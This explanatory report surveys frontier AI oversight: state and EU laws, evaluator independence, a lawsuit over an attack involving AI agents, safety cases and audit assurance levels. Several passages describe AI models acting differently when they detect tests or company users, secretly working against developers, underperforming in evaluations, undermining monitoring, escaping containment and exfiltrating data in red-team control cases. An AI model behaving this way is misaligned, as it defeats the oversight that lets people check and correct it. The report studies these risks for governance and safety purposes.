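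SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about their compliance with their own frameworks, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law doesn't require routine inspections, so the Attorney General depends on published documents, incident reports and whistleblowers.

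New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, would have tested danger directly by forbidding developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended act instead follows what Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the "same core regulatory template" as the laws of California and Illinois.

Illinois's AI safety law requires large developers to hire an independent third party each year to audit their compliance with the law and assess their internal controls for compliance, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* finds no counterpart in California or New York. The auditor could object if a company's framework left out a required subject, or if the company promised a test and never ran it. The auditor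 does not have to test a model or decide whether the company's thresholds are low enough.

The developer must also report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency agency and the Attorney General within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury (Illinois Senate Republicans, *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards*, 2026). These reports give the state information that neither the auditor nor the framework provides, but they cover only incidents the developer has noticed, and Anthropic took months to find the three breaches described earlier.

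Illinois requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices and to have technical expertise in frontier AI safety. But Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI auditing has no standard for a rigorous audit. The first Illinois auditors may therefore have to borrow from financial or security auditing, whose methods are better suited to checking records and controls than to searching for unknown failures.

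California has begun to regulate AI auditors through two 2026 measures, described in Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. SB 813 asks the state's Government Operations Agency to convene working groups that will set standards and procedures for independent verification organisations, which check AI developers' work. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and bars anyone unregistered from offering or conducting AI audits. Neither measure directly requires anyone to check a frontier developer. Customers can use the register to identify auditors, but how much a listing indicates about an auditor's quality will depend on the standards the working groups write. Virginia has ordered a study of licensing for auditors, which could lead to a bill in 2027.

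### Europe's wider powers, and Washington's voluntary accord

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations carries systemic risk, meaning it could cause serious, large-scale harm. The developer must evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including attempts to make it misbehave, then assess and reduce the risks, secure the model and report serious incidents. Developers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

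The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they meet these duties. Developers that sign its safety chapter choose their own criteria for acceptable risk but must justify them to the Commission's AI Office. They also agree to have independent outsiders evaluate their models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer has looked for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. Because the code is voluntary, NPR describes outside evaluation in Europe as recommended rather than required.

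If a developer's documents are insufficient, the Commission can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access to the model, including its source code. It can also order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model. These powers allow an official to find that a developer followed its framework perfectly and still did too little. The Commission has had these powers only since August 2026, so it is too early to tell how firmly it will use them.

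The White House Accord calls for a more ambitious assessment than the state laws do, but has no means of enforcing it. Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI, the company behind the Grok models, signed it with President Trump. They agreed to monitor their systems' abilities and behaviour and to have an outside auditor or evaluator assess their safety practices. To find out whether the controls work, an assessor may have to attack them as well as check that they exist.

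Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the Accord does not define who may carry out the assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai's firm sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from stricter qualifications, but the Accord does leave these points open. One developer could invite specialists to spend months attacking its monitoring system while another commissioned a two-week review of its policies, and both would have kept the same promise.

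The European penalties are also much larger. A developer with annual revenue of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million in Europe, but at most $1 million for a single violation in California, which is about 26 minutes of its revenue. Several violations would cost more, and a public finding of dishonesty might cost the company far more than the fine, but the state penalties alone would not justify delaying a profitable model for long.

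### California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack

On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the suit accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law. Both legal grounds long predate frontier AI. Bonta calls the attack one of 80 known incidents. He argues that it was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight, according to Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

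The nuisance claim concerns the danger itself, so OpenAI could not answer it just by proving that it had followed its own framework. The state also alleges deception, which requires comparing what OpenAI said about safety with what it did. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices at issue. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a challenge every major AI laboratory has identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published.

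No court has ruled on the allegations. The lawsuit is a slow substitute for an audit, because it was filed four months after the attack and a judgment could take years. But it lets the state demand internal documents that OpenAI would not have to show a voluntary assessor.

### Who pays the evaluators

Only a few dozen organisations in the world evaluate frontier AI, according to Andrew Freedman, whose non-profit, Fathom, campaigns for independent verification. Besides METR, they include Apollo Research, which looks for models that secretly work against their developers, and Transluce, which studies how models behave and builds tools for examining them.

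METR refuses payment from AI companies and their employees, and took none from OpenAI for its review of the Hugging Face incident. But it accepts free use of the companies' models, and has disclosed that this, along with its access to unreleased models, "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies". It also shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and some of its people have close personal relationships with company employees.

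Refusing fees removes the most obvious reason to please a client, but an evaluator of unreleased models still depends on the developer for access to them, much as Gujarat's auditors depended on factories for their income. A developer that dislikes a report can invite a different evaluator next time. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another evaluator, said that outsiders often get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its release.

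Commercial assessors have money at stake as well as access. In mid-September, Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, whose staff would work inside Anthropic as evaluators. Under a separate business relationship, Accenture also promotes Anthropic's AI tools to large companies, so a critical report could hurt sales of those tools. The two firms' press releases did not mention this conflict. Readers of the evaluators' report would want to know about it, although it does not show that the evaluators will be lenient.

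Commercial firms have experience testing controls, keeping evidence and managing conflicts. Desai reports that an American accountants' body and the certifier AIUC have announced a service that combines quarterly technical tests of AI agents with a SOC 2 examination, the kind of security report Ontario's scribe vendors could supply. Repeated tests would suit a product that changes every few weeks better than a three-year certificate would.

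Government institutes do not rely on fees from developers. The UK's AISI has a public budget and published its own incident report, including unflattering details. But no British law requires developers to give it a model before release, so it too depends on their goodwill. The European Commission is in a stronger position because it can demand access.

It may be impossible to staff all these bodies with people who have no ties to the industry. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that anyone with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths with the people they assess. Disclosure is a partial remedy, and several evaluators have adopted AEF-1, a voluntary standard that requires them to answer questions about their working conditions and conflicts of interest. The public learned through these disclosures that SecureBio had four days with GPT-6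 Astra. The chair of the AI Evaluator Forum, the industry group behind the standard, works at Transluce. Evaluators who write their own standard have good reason to demand more time and access, but less reason to be strict about their own connections.

### The promise of an insider's access

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that frontier developers bring outside evaluators into their offices. The evaluators could verify that a company was slowing its work, which is hard to judge from published results. Krywko reports that Amodei offered evaluators at Anthropic access comparable to that of its own risk teams, and the right to publish. Anthropic could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but could not redact findings just because they were unfavourable. The same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that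 his company would follow.

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, thought the proposal naive. He argued that auditors mainly need access to people, because a million documents are as useless to them as none. He also feared that auditors who have a desk at the company and go to the Friday drinks will find it hard to criticise people who have become almost friends. To reduce this risk, a company could rotate assessors or make them wait before taking a job there, but assessors who move on every few weeks may leave just as employees begin to trust them.

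Evaluators inside a company may also change the behaviour they are studying. Researchers at Transluce gave frontier models the same tasks while varying who the user appeared to be. The models tended to answer more cautiously and reason at greater length when the user appeared to be an AI company employee. The average effects were small, but an embedded evaluator using a company account should check that the model behaves the same way with an ordinary customer.

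METR's 11-week investigation inside Anthropic is better evidence of what such access can achieve than any of the pledges, because it produced a public, outside estimate directly relevant to one of the company's thresholds.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR and Redwood Research.

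Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally and without details, that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted in The Indian Express article *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the true reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, and he denied having done so.

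Wang gave a different account, writing that OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed the inbox for her work and could not get the IT department to remove her access afterwards.

OpenAI said that all three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. Its research leaders described "a significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the three had disclosed, and denied that the company had ever dismissed anyone for raising concerns (the full statement is in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*). KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling "went beyond" their work with an outside evaluation group. METR declined to comment.

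No independent party has established which account is right, and OpenAI has not published the evidence from its investigation. OpenAI's phrase "went beyond" suggests that contact with an outside evaluator was part of the complaint. A company can have a legitimate reason to discipline an employee for giving an evaluator information outside the agreed scope. But employees who have seen these dismissals and do not know what the three did wrong may well tell evaluators as little as possible.

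SB 53 protects certain employees who report a catastrophic danger to the Attorney General, federal authorities or responsible people inside the company, but it does not list private evaluators such as METR as recipients. In Illinois, SB 315 will require confidential reporting channels and protect employees who raise safety concerns, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

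In a public letter, the three urged OpenAI to keep working with outside researchers and to preserve people's ability to monitor its models. OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations and was finalising contracts with assessors.

### What OpenAI signed in November

On 22 September, OpenAI published its expectations of assessors, including time to fix problems before findings are made public (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). On 16 November, it announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models.

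ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each firm will do. Apollo will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will assess alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error. Transluce will review the evaluations OpenAI uses to check its models' alignment after initial training. Goodfire will help OpenAI's researchers debug and align models during training, and will publish its findings. Goodfire's work could be very useful, but a firm that helps fix a model is a poor choice to judge whether the fix worked.

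Transluce has published the terms of its assessment in unusual detail in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. From early December, its staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI with a few models, including at least one that only OpenAI uses. They will be able to read the models' unedited reasoning, selected internal evaluations and many transcripts of earlier runs. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether they get it. OpenAI pays for computing, equipment and workspace, but does not pay Transluce or its staff. Each person Transluce sends needs OpenAI's approval.

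Transluce will write its own report, but OpenAI will see it first and may request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can say publicly if restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions, and it will list the requests OpenAI refused, so readers can at least learn where information is missing. The complete version will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear complaints about access.

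Another clause bars Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. An unreleased model powered most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack. If Transluce found a similar model behaving in a similar way, the board committee would learn of it but the public would not. OpenAI has a commercial reason to keep unreleased models secret, but they may be the most capable and the least tested.

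Transluce wrote that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Mother Jones reported in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that METR's assessment will also be less extensive than the one METR proposed in October, when it called for access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months, but OpenAI can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty.

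Access to staff is even more limited. Apollo may speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved, and must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation with anyone else. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for such arrangements, and that it expects to deepen them.

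Suppose that five employees know about a flaw and OpenAI's list of approved employees includes one in ten, chosen without regard to the flaw. The chance that none of the five is on the list is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. An assessor can request a conversation with someone else, but has to know whom to ask for. One advantage of the list, after October's dismissals, is that an approved employee can point to written permission to talk.

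Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors and notes that OpenAI invited them voluntarily, but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's pledge. The published terms support both judgements. OpenAI says the programme supports its commitments under the White House Accord. The Accord's vague wording makes those commitments much easier to meet. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027 but have not settled the details.

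### Holding a company to its own promises

State legislators had good reasons to build their laws on developers' own frameworks. The leading developers had already written them, so the laws could take effect quickly. An auditor can also use dated records to check whether a developer kept a promise to test each new model for hacking ability before release. Specialists disagree, however, about whether a model is too dangerous to release, as Anthropic and its critics disagreed about whether AI had doubled the pace of the company's research. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that it is still hard to build evaluations that measure what assessors want them to. A law that required proof of safety would therefore rely on tests that may not measure safety.

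This approach also gives a voluntary document legal force. In California, a developer that falsely claims to follow its framework can be penalized for both the false claim and the failure to comply. Such an audit might have caught some of OpenAI's failures before July. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, an Illinois framework must cover risks from a developer's internal use of its models as well as from the models it releases. If OpenAI had promised to stop any run after a confirmed alarm, an auditor who read the records for 27 June could have reported a breach.

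But if OpenAI had promised only to "review" alarms, the same auditor would have found nothing wrong. The law therefore rewards modest promises. Suppose a developer has a 5% chance of failing to keep any given promise, independently of the others. With n promises, the chance of at least one breach is

1 − 0.95ⁿ.

A developer that makes three promises has about a 14% chance of breaking at least one, compared with about 40% for a developer that makes ten. If the second developer keeps nine of its ten promises, it has probably done more for safety than the first, but only the first has a clean audit. The second developer's lawyers would therefore advise it to make only three promises.

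A developer with two frameworks, as Anthropic has, could also limit its legal exposure by putting only the promises it can most easily keep in the one auditors check, and its more ambitious promises in the one no law refers to. Having two frameworks is not improper in itself, and California's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk also applies outside the official framework.

There is no good evidence yet that the laws have weakened any developer's commitments. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development soon after SB 53 took effect, but the reported motive was competition. The episode does show that a published promise does little to constrain a company willing to change it. California's requirement to publish every framework and every material change may discourage some companies from weakening their commitments, but it did not stop Anthropic.

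A legal minimum would reduce the incentive for developers to promise little, and the European system goes partway towards one by letting the Commission reject a developer's criteria as inadequate. To do this, the Commission needs officials who can argue with the developer's specialists. Chiodo says an audit team needs an expert to match every role on the development team. Regulators must compete for those experts with the companies they regulate.

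## Safety cases, from the Nimrod aircraft to frontier AI

A regulator with few specialists can make the company do more of the explaining. Under a safety case regime, the organisation that runs a dangerous system must argue that the system is safe enough for a stated use, and the regulator looks for flaws in the argument. Britain has long used the method in nuclear power, offshore oil and military aviation, and developers of frontier AI have begun to use it too.

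### The parts of a safety case

The UK Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Tim Kelly, a safety engineer at the University of York whose work the manual follows, says people tend to neglect the argument, which explains why the evidence supports the claim that the system is safe. They collect test reports and leave the reader to work out what the reports prove. A good case also records its assumptions and the known reasons for doubting it, which specialists call defeaters.

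The maker of an AI medical scribe might set out a small part of its case like this (the figures are invented):

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | In routine appointments with a family doctor, no more than 5 in 10,000 filed notes will name the wrong drug |
| Argument | The scribe seldom names the wrong drug, and doctors catch most of these errors before they file the note |
| Evidence | The scribe named the wrong drug in 6 of 3,000 recorded appointments. In a trial, doctors caught 90% of the wrong drugs that testers had planted in notes |
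| Assumptions | The recordings resemble real appointments, and doctors check notes as carefully at work as they did in the trial |
| Reasons for doubt | Doctors may check less carefully once they trust the scribe, and the scribe's own errors may be harder to spot than the planted ones |

The scribe's error rate is 0.2%, and doctors miss a tenth of the errors, so about 2 in 10,000 filed notes would name the wrong drug. If busy doctors caught only half of the errors, 10 in 10,000 would, which is twice the limit. The claim holds only while doctors catch at least three-quarters of the errors, so a hospital that buys the product knows to measure that share. A checklist might require only that a doctor review each note, and a vendor could satisfy it by adding a button marked "reviewed".

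### Why Britain moved away from detailed rules

Until 1974, British workplace safety depended largely on separate rules for each industry, which officials wrote in response to accidents. The rules prescribed specific solutions, and officials could not revise them as fast as the technology changed. The 1974 Health and Safety at Work Act set general goals instead. It did not require safety cases, but they became common in high-risk industries. After an explosion and fires on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Lord Cullen's public inquiry led to regulations that made safety cases compulsory offshore. Cullen wanted operators to use a safety case to demonstrate safety to themselves as well as to the regulator, and to keep discussing it with the regulator.

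Kelly (2011), in *Safety Cases*, lists two weaknesses of detailed rules, and both apply equally well to AI. Developers know more about their products than regulators do, and rules are often written without the reasons behind them, so nobody can tell whether they still make sense for a new design.

Kelly also holds that nobody can argue that a system is safe without saying how people will use it. That is hard to do for a general-purpose AI model, which people might use to write a school essay or to run a company's servers. In commercial aviation, the aircraft's manufacturer, the maintenance organisation and the airline each make a separate safety argument. According to the Military Aviation Authority, this works because airlines fly in stable, well-understood conditions. AI agents do not yet operate in such conditions.

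### The loss of Nimrod XV230

The Nimrod was a British military reconnaissance aircraft that entered service in 1969. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had reached a very hot air duct in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not get to. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, investigated the wider causes and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). In the executive summary, which a training company republished as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, he traced the danger to design decisions from about 1969, 1979 and 1989. He thought the fuel had most likely overflowed during the refuelling.

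A safety case should have caught this. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, carried out the first two phases of the work, and a Ministry of Defence team carried out the third, with the defence technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The work took nearly four years, ended in 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the review quoted in the London Review of Books.

The engineers listed the fire hazard as H73, but BAE Systems left it "Open" and "Unclassified". In all, 40% of the hazards were open and 30% unclassified, and Haddon-Cave found that the company had deliberately kept the scale of this from its customer. The Ministry's team later rated H73 "Tolerable". The team's former leader told the inquest that the analysts had graded an explosion in that bay "improbable", and that a higher grade would have led to further action, Army Technology reported.

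The Military Aviation Authority's manual lists the factual errors behind such ratings. According to the safety case, the bay had fire detection and fire suppression, but it had neither. The engineers also wrote that the hot duct was used only during engine start, but crews used it throughout the flight to supply extra air conditioning. They relied on insulation that had gaps and was missing in places.

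The engineers estimated the chance of a leak from a fuel coupling, a joint between pipes, at one in a million flying hours. In 1988 the fleet had about 30 such leaks. If the fleet flew 10,000 hours a year, the engineers' rate would give one leak in a century. Even if the rate applied to each coupling, and each aircraft had 100 of them, it would give only one leak a year.

The people who flew and maintained the aircraft could have corrected several of these errors, but none of those at its home base, RAF Kinloss, helped to write the safety case, and few knew it existed. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, recalled that officials signed it off during a PowerPoint presentation. QinetiQ approved it without reading any of BAE Systems' reports. In November 2004, while work on the safety case continued, a hot-air duct ruptured on another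 Nimrod. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call".

He thought this happened because everyone involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" after 30 years of successful flying. They believed they were documenting something they already knew, so the job became a paperwork exercise. He concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the loss. The leaks and the ruptured duct were on record before XV230 took off, which supports his conclusion, although it is a confident one to draw in hindsight. A simple checklist would also have helped, because anyone checking for a fire suppression system would have found that there wasn't one.

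### Leveson's objection

*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) describes Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, as probably the most prominent critic of safety cases. She objects that arguing for safety invites confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a conclusion and to discount the rest. Even an honest and competent engineer will look for reasons to think an aircraft is safe if her job is to show that it is. If her job were to show that it was dangerous, she would look in other places and might read the same data differently.

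The objection is strongest if a team can produce a convincing case whether or not the system is safe. Suppose that 80% of the systems that reach this stage are safe enough, and that engineers complete an acceptable case for 95% of those. If they also manage it for 90% of the unsafe ones, a completed case raises the probability that a system is safe only from 80% to

(0.8 × 0.95) / (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.9) ≈ 81%.

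If tough reviewers let through 30% of the unsafe systems, the figure is about 93%. A safety case is therefore better evidence of safety when fewer unsafe systems can get one.

Nimrod fits Leveson's description well, and Haddon-Cave made a similar complaint. He listed a dozen general shortcomings of military safety cases, including a habit of arguing that equipment was safe instead of asking how its hazards might make it unsafe. He also noted that witnesses at the earlier inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash had described bureaucratic safety cases, overuse of consultants and audits that followed paper trails.

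One accident cannot show whether safety cases work in general. Wilkinson, in a review of Leveson's paper that the US Chemical Safety Board published, thought she had given Nimrod too much weight compared with researchers who took a more favourable view. He called one of her criticisms unsubstantiated and contrary to published data, such as those from the North Sea, but accepted that the paper contained useful reminders of the method's limits. However, a review of the method by Sujan et al. (2016) cites studies, including Leveson's, that found little evidence of how well it works as a regulatory tool. Industries usually change other things when they adopt safety cases, so the effect of safety cases is hard to isolate.

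### Three replies, and how Nimrod tests them

Defenders of safety cases accept that the people who write them can fool themselves, and propose remedies such as independent challenge. Kelly warned that organisations tend to train people to build safety cases but neglect to teach them how to criticise one. Appointing an independent adviser is not enough, since Nimrod nominally had one. The adviser must read the work, know enough to dispute it and be able to withhold approval.

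Another reply is to record the evidence against the claim alongside the evidence for it. The scribe's maker did this in the table above, so a reviewer who doubts that doctors check carefully can go straight to that assumption. The Nimrod engineers also recorded some of their doubts, by marking unresolved hazards "Open", but this did no good because the project went ahead anyway. Recording a doubt is useful only if work has to stop until the doubt is resolved, or at least if a named person has to explain why work should continue.

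The best answer to Leveson's objection is to pay someone to try to prove the system unsafe. Haddon-Cave moved in this direction by recommending that the Ministry rename safety cases "Risk Cases". He also endorsed advice from Kelly and his York colleague John McDermid that the writers should argue that "the risks are controlled", since no system is absolutely safe. They should also say where more work is needed. A new name alone will not change much, but an engineer who must show that a fire risk is under control at least has to consider that risk first.

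Haddon-Cave still considered safety cases "invaluable". He wanted them to be short and easy to understand, and he wanted the armed services to write them with help from front-line crews instead of handing the work to industry. The people who run a system should help make the argument for its safety because they know best how it works, but someone independent should decide whether that argument is good enough.

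### Safety cases for AI models that do not exist yet

The UK's AISI has done much to bring safety cases to frontier AI. Its researchers and their collaborators have published outlines of safety cases, usually called sketches, for hypothetical systems. In an "inability" case, the developer argues that a model lacks the skill to cause a certain harm. In a "control" case, the developer accepts that the model might try to cause harm, but argues that monitoring and other restrictions would stop it.

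A sketch of a control safety case by researchers at AISI and Redwood Research concerns an AI agent inside a company that might try to smuggle out confidential data. A red team builds a version of the agent that deliberately attempts this against the company's safeguards, and the developer uses that version's success rate to estimate the risk in real use. The argument assumes that the red team has drawn out the agent's full ability to steal data, that the safeguards work as well in use as in the test, and that the developer extrapolates cautiously. Because the core evidence comes from people trying to defeat the claim, the design addresses Leveson's criticism more directly than most safety cases do.

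Anthropic published hypothetical examples of safety cases in 2024. In one scenario, the developer cannot rule out that the model is able to cause a catastrophe, or that it can deliberately underperform in tests and undermine monitoring. The developer therefore cannot rely on the easy argument that the model is incapable of serious harm. The Nimrod team started from the opposite assumption, that the aircraft was already safe. The examples show what a developer would need to argue, but no real model has been held to them.

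Researchers from the older safety industries are not satisfied with these outlines. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) calls on AI researchers to rethink the foundations of frontier safety cases and draw on established practice. Its criticism deserves attention because all three authors are at the University of York, which helped develop the methods the outlines borrow. However, nobody can yet trace most of a large model's behaviour to its parts, whereas an aircraft engineer can inspect a duct and calculate its temperature.

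### OpenAI's proposal

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should need "structured safety documentation" before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It presented full safety cases as an aspiration and doubted that they could soon be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because models become more complex in unexpected ways at each new level of ability. Its first guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and investigations of incidents in which a model misbehaves.

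The proposal's most useful feature is its timing. Kelly complained that engineers often write a safety case after finishing the design, when the findings can no longer change it. He called the result an "apologetic" safety case, in which the writers explain why a flaw does not matter. The Hugging Face attack happened during internal testing, so a safety case written just before public release would have come too late. A training run also has a more clearly defined setting than a public product, because the developer controls the computers, the tasks and the network.

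OpenAI had already done something similar without the documents. In August, it held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it used smaller runs to test its safeguards and gather evidence about the model's behaviour, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. It restarted the run on 28 August, a month before publishing the guidelines.

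Mowshowitz doubted that the proposal would be enough, but wrote in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that full implementation would put OpenAI "miles ahead" of present practice. Full implementation was far from assured, because the company was still working on a framework to turn the guidelines into rules.

OpenAI had reported by 18 November, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), that it had introduced safety cases and now required a safety review before a model moved from research to employee use, and again before public release. It trains frontier models without live internet access, and has teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet, escape their restrictions or contact agents they should be isolated from. Its Safety Advisory Group "may" review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. To judge the safety cases, an outsider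 would have to read them, not just a description of the process.

### Which Nimrod failures the AI versions would prevent

OpenAI's containment tests guard well against the worst factual errors in the Nimrod case. The Nimrod engineers relied on a fire suppression system that did not exist, much as Anthropic relied on test machines being offline when they were connected to the internet. A team that keeps trying to reach the internet will find this kind of mistake, as long as it attacks the systems the company uses rather than a tidier copy.

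Outsourcing to people who don't know the system is also a smaller danger, since AI developers write these documents themselves. They are more likely to leave out colleagues who know something inconvenient, such as the OpenAI staff who saw warning signs before the Hugging Face attack. Following Haddon-Cave's advice to involve front-line crews would mean consulting the people who run training jobs and answer alarms at night.

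AI safety cases have weaker protections against going out of date. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed new kinds of failure that existing evaluations had missed. OpenAI suspended access, wrote new evaluations and added monitoring before it restored limited access. A living safety case should work this way, but the response depended on someone noticing the failures. OpenAI published this account on the same day it discovered its agents' part in the Hugging Face attack.

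A model with evaluation awareness can recognize a test and behave better during it. The Nimrod engineers never faced this problem, since a faulty coupling leaks whether or not anyone is inspecting it. A control case partly avoids the problem because the red team tells its version of the model to attack, so the result does not depend on the model revealing its own intentions. However, the result still depends on the red team being at least as inventive as the model.

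The sign-off is the weakest point. The Nimrod project went ahead with 40% of its hazards still open, and OpenAI's September and November posts do not specify how many doubts, or which ones, should halt a training run. The Ministry of Defence both created the risk and regulated it, but it now keeps the regulator organisationally separate from the people who prepare the safety argument. OpenAI's reviewers belong to the company or its foundation. The outside assessors it has since invited can criticise what they see, but the published terms do not let them stop a run.

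On 1 December, OpenAI proposed common industry standards that would require developers to prove their safeguards were adequate whenever a model was about to pass a capability threshold. Its leaders left open how anyone would enforce the standards and what role governments might play. They suggested basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that laboratories' figures are hard to compare and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculates its own figures with internal code, so outsiders cannot check them, and a developer could decide for itself when its next safety case was due.

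## Proposals for audits that track actual risk

Outsiders who cannot check a developer's own figures may turn to a published audit, but they often do not know how much the auditor saw. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving every audit of a frontier developer a grade, called an AI Assurance Level (AAL). The grade would indicate how much confidence the audit's conclusions deserve, given the auditor's access and checks.

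### Four levels of assurance

| Level | Time | What the auditor can see | Main checks | What the audit could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | A few weeks to a few months | Answers from several versions of a model, with safeguards on and off, plus some internal documents | Private tests for dangerous abilities, limited red teaming | Gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment |
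| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months | Some model internals, samples of training logs, records of decisions and past incidents, staff from several departments | Repeating some of the company's own evaluations, confirming that the tested model is the one in use | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 (high) | Several years | Everything inside the models, training data, any decision or relevant employee | Constant monitoring, review of major decisions as they happen | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
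| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous | The same, plus tamper-evident logs and buildings at short notice | Hardware inspection, surprise visits, several independent teams | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

At AAL-1, an auditor takes the company's statements largely on trust. She might report that three weeks of tests found no evidence that a system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. At AAL-2, she could add that she had reproduced the company's evaluations and confirmed that staff followed the release procedure. AAL-4 is for readers who assume that the company will cheat if it can, such as a government checking whether a rival country's developers are keeping an agreement.

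Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage among the first AAL-1 audits. The six weeks Transluce plans to spend at OpenAI would be too short for AAL-2, which takes months. Some of the paper's many authors work for METR, Transluce, Apollo Research or the AI Underwriting Company, all of which could gain if demand for audits grew.

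AAL-3 is very difficult today and AAL-4 infeasible, in their judgement, though heavy investment might make both possible during 2027. One obstacle is proving that the company has left nothing out of what it shows auditors. An employee can switch off a safeguard in seconds or carry a model out of a data centre on a USB stick. Auditors could compare a company's computing capacity with its records of what it ran, but even a small gap could hide a large training run. If a company could perform 10²⁷ operations in a year and its records accounted for 97% of them, the other 3% would be 3 × 10²⁵ operations, three times the amount of training computation above which European law presumes that a model carries systemic risk.

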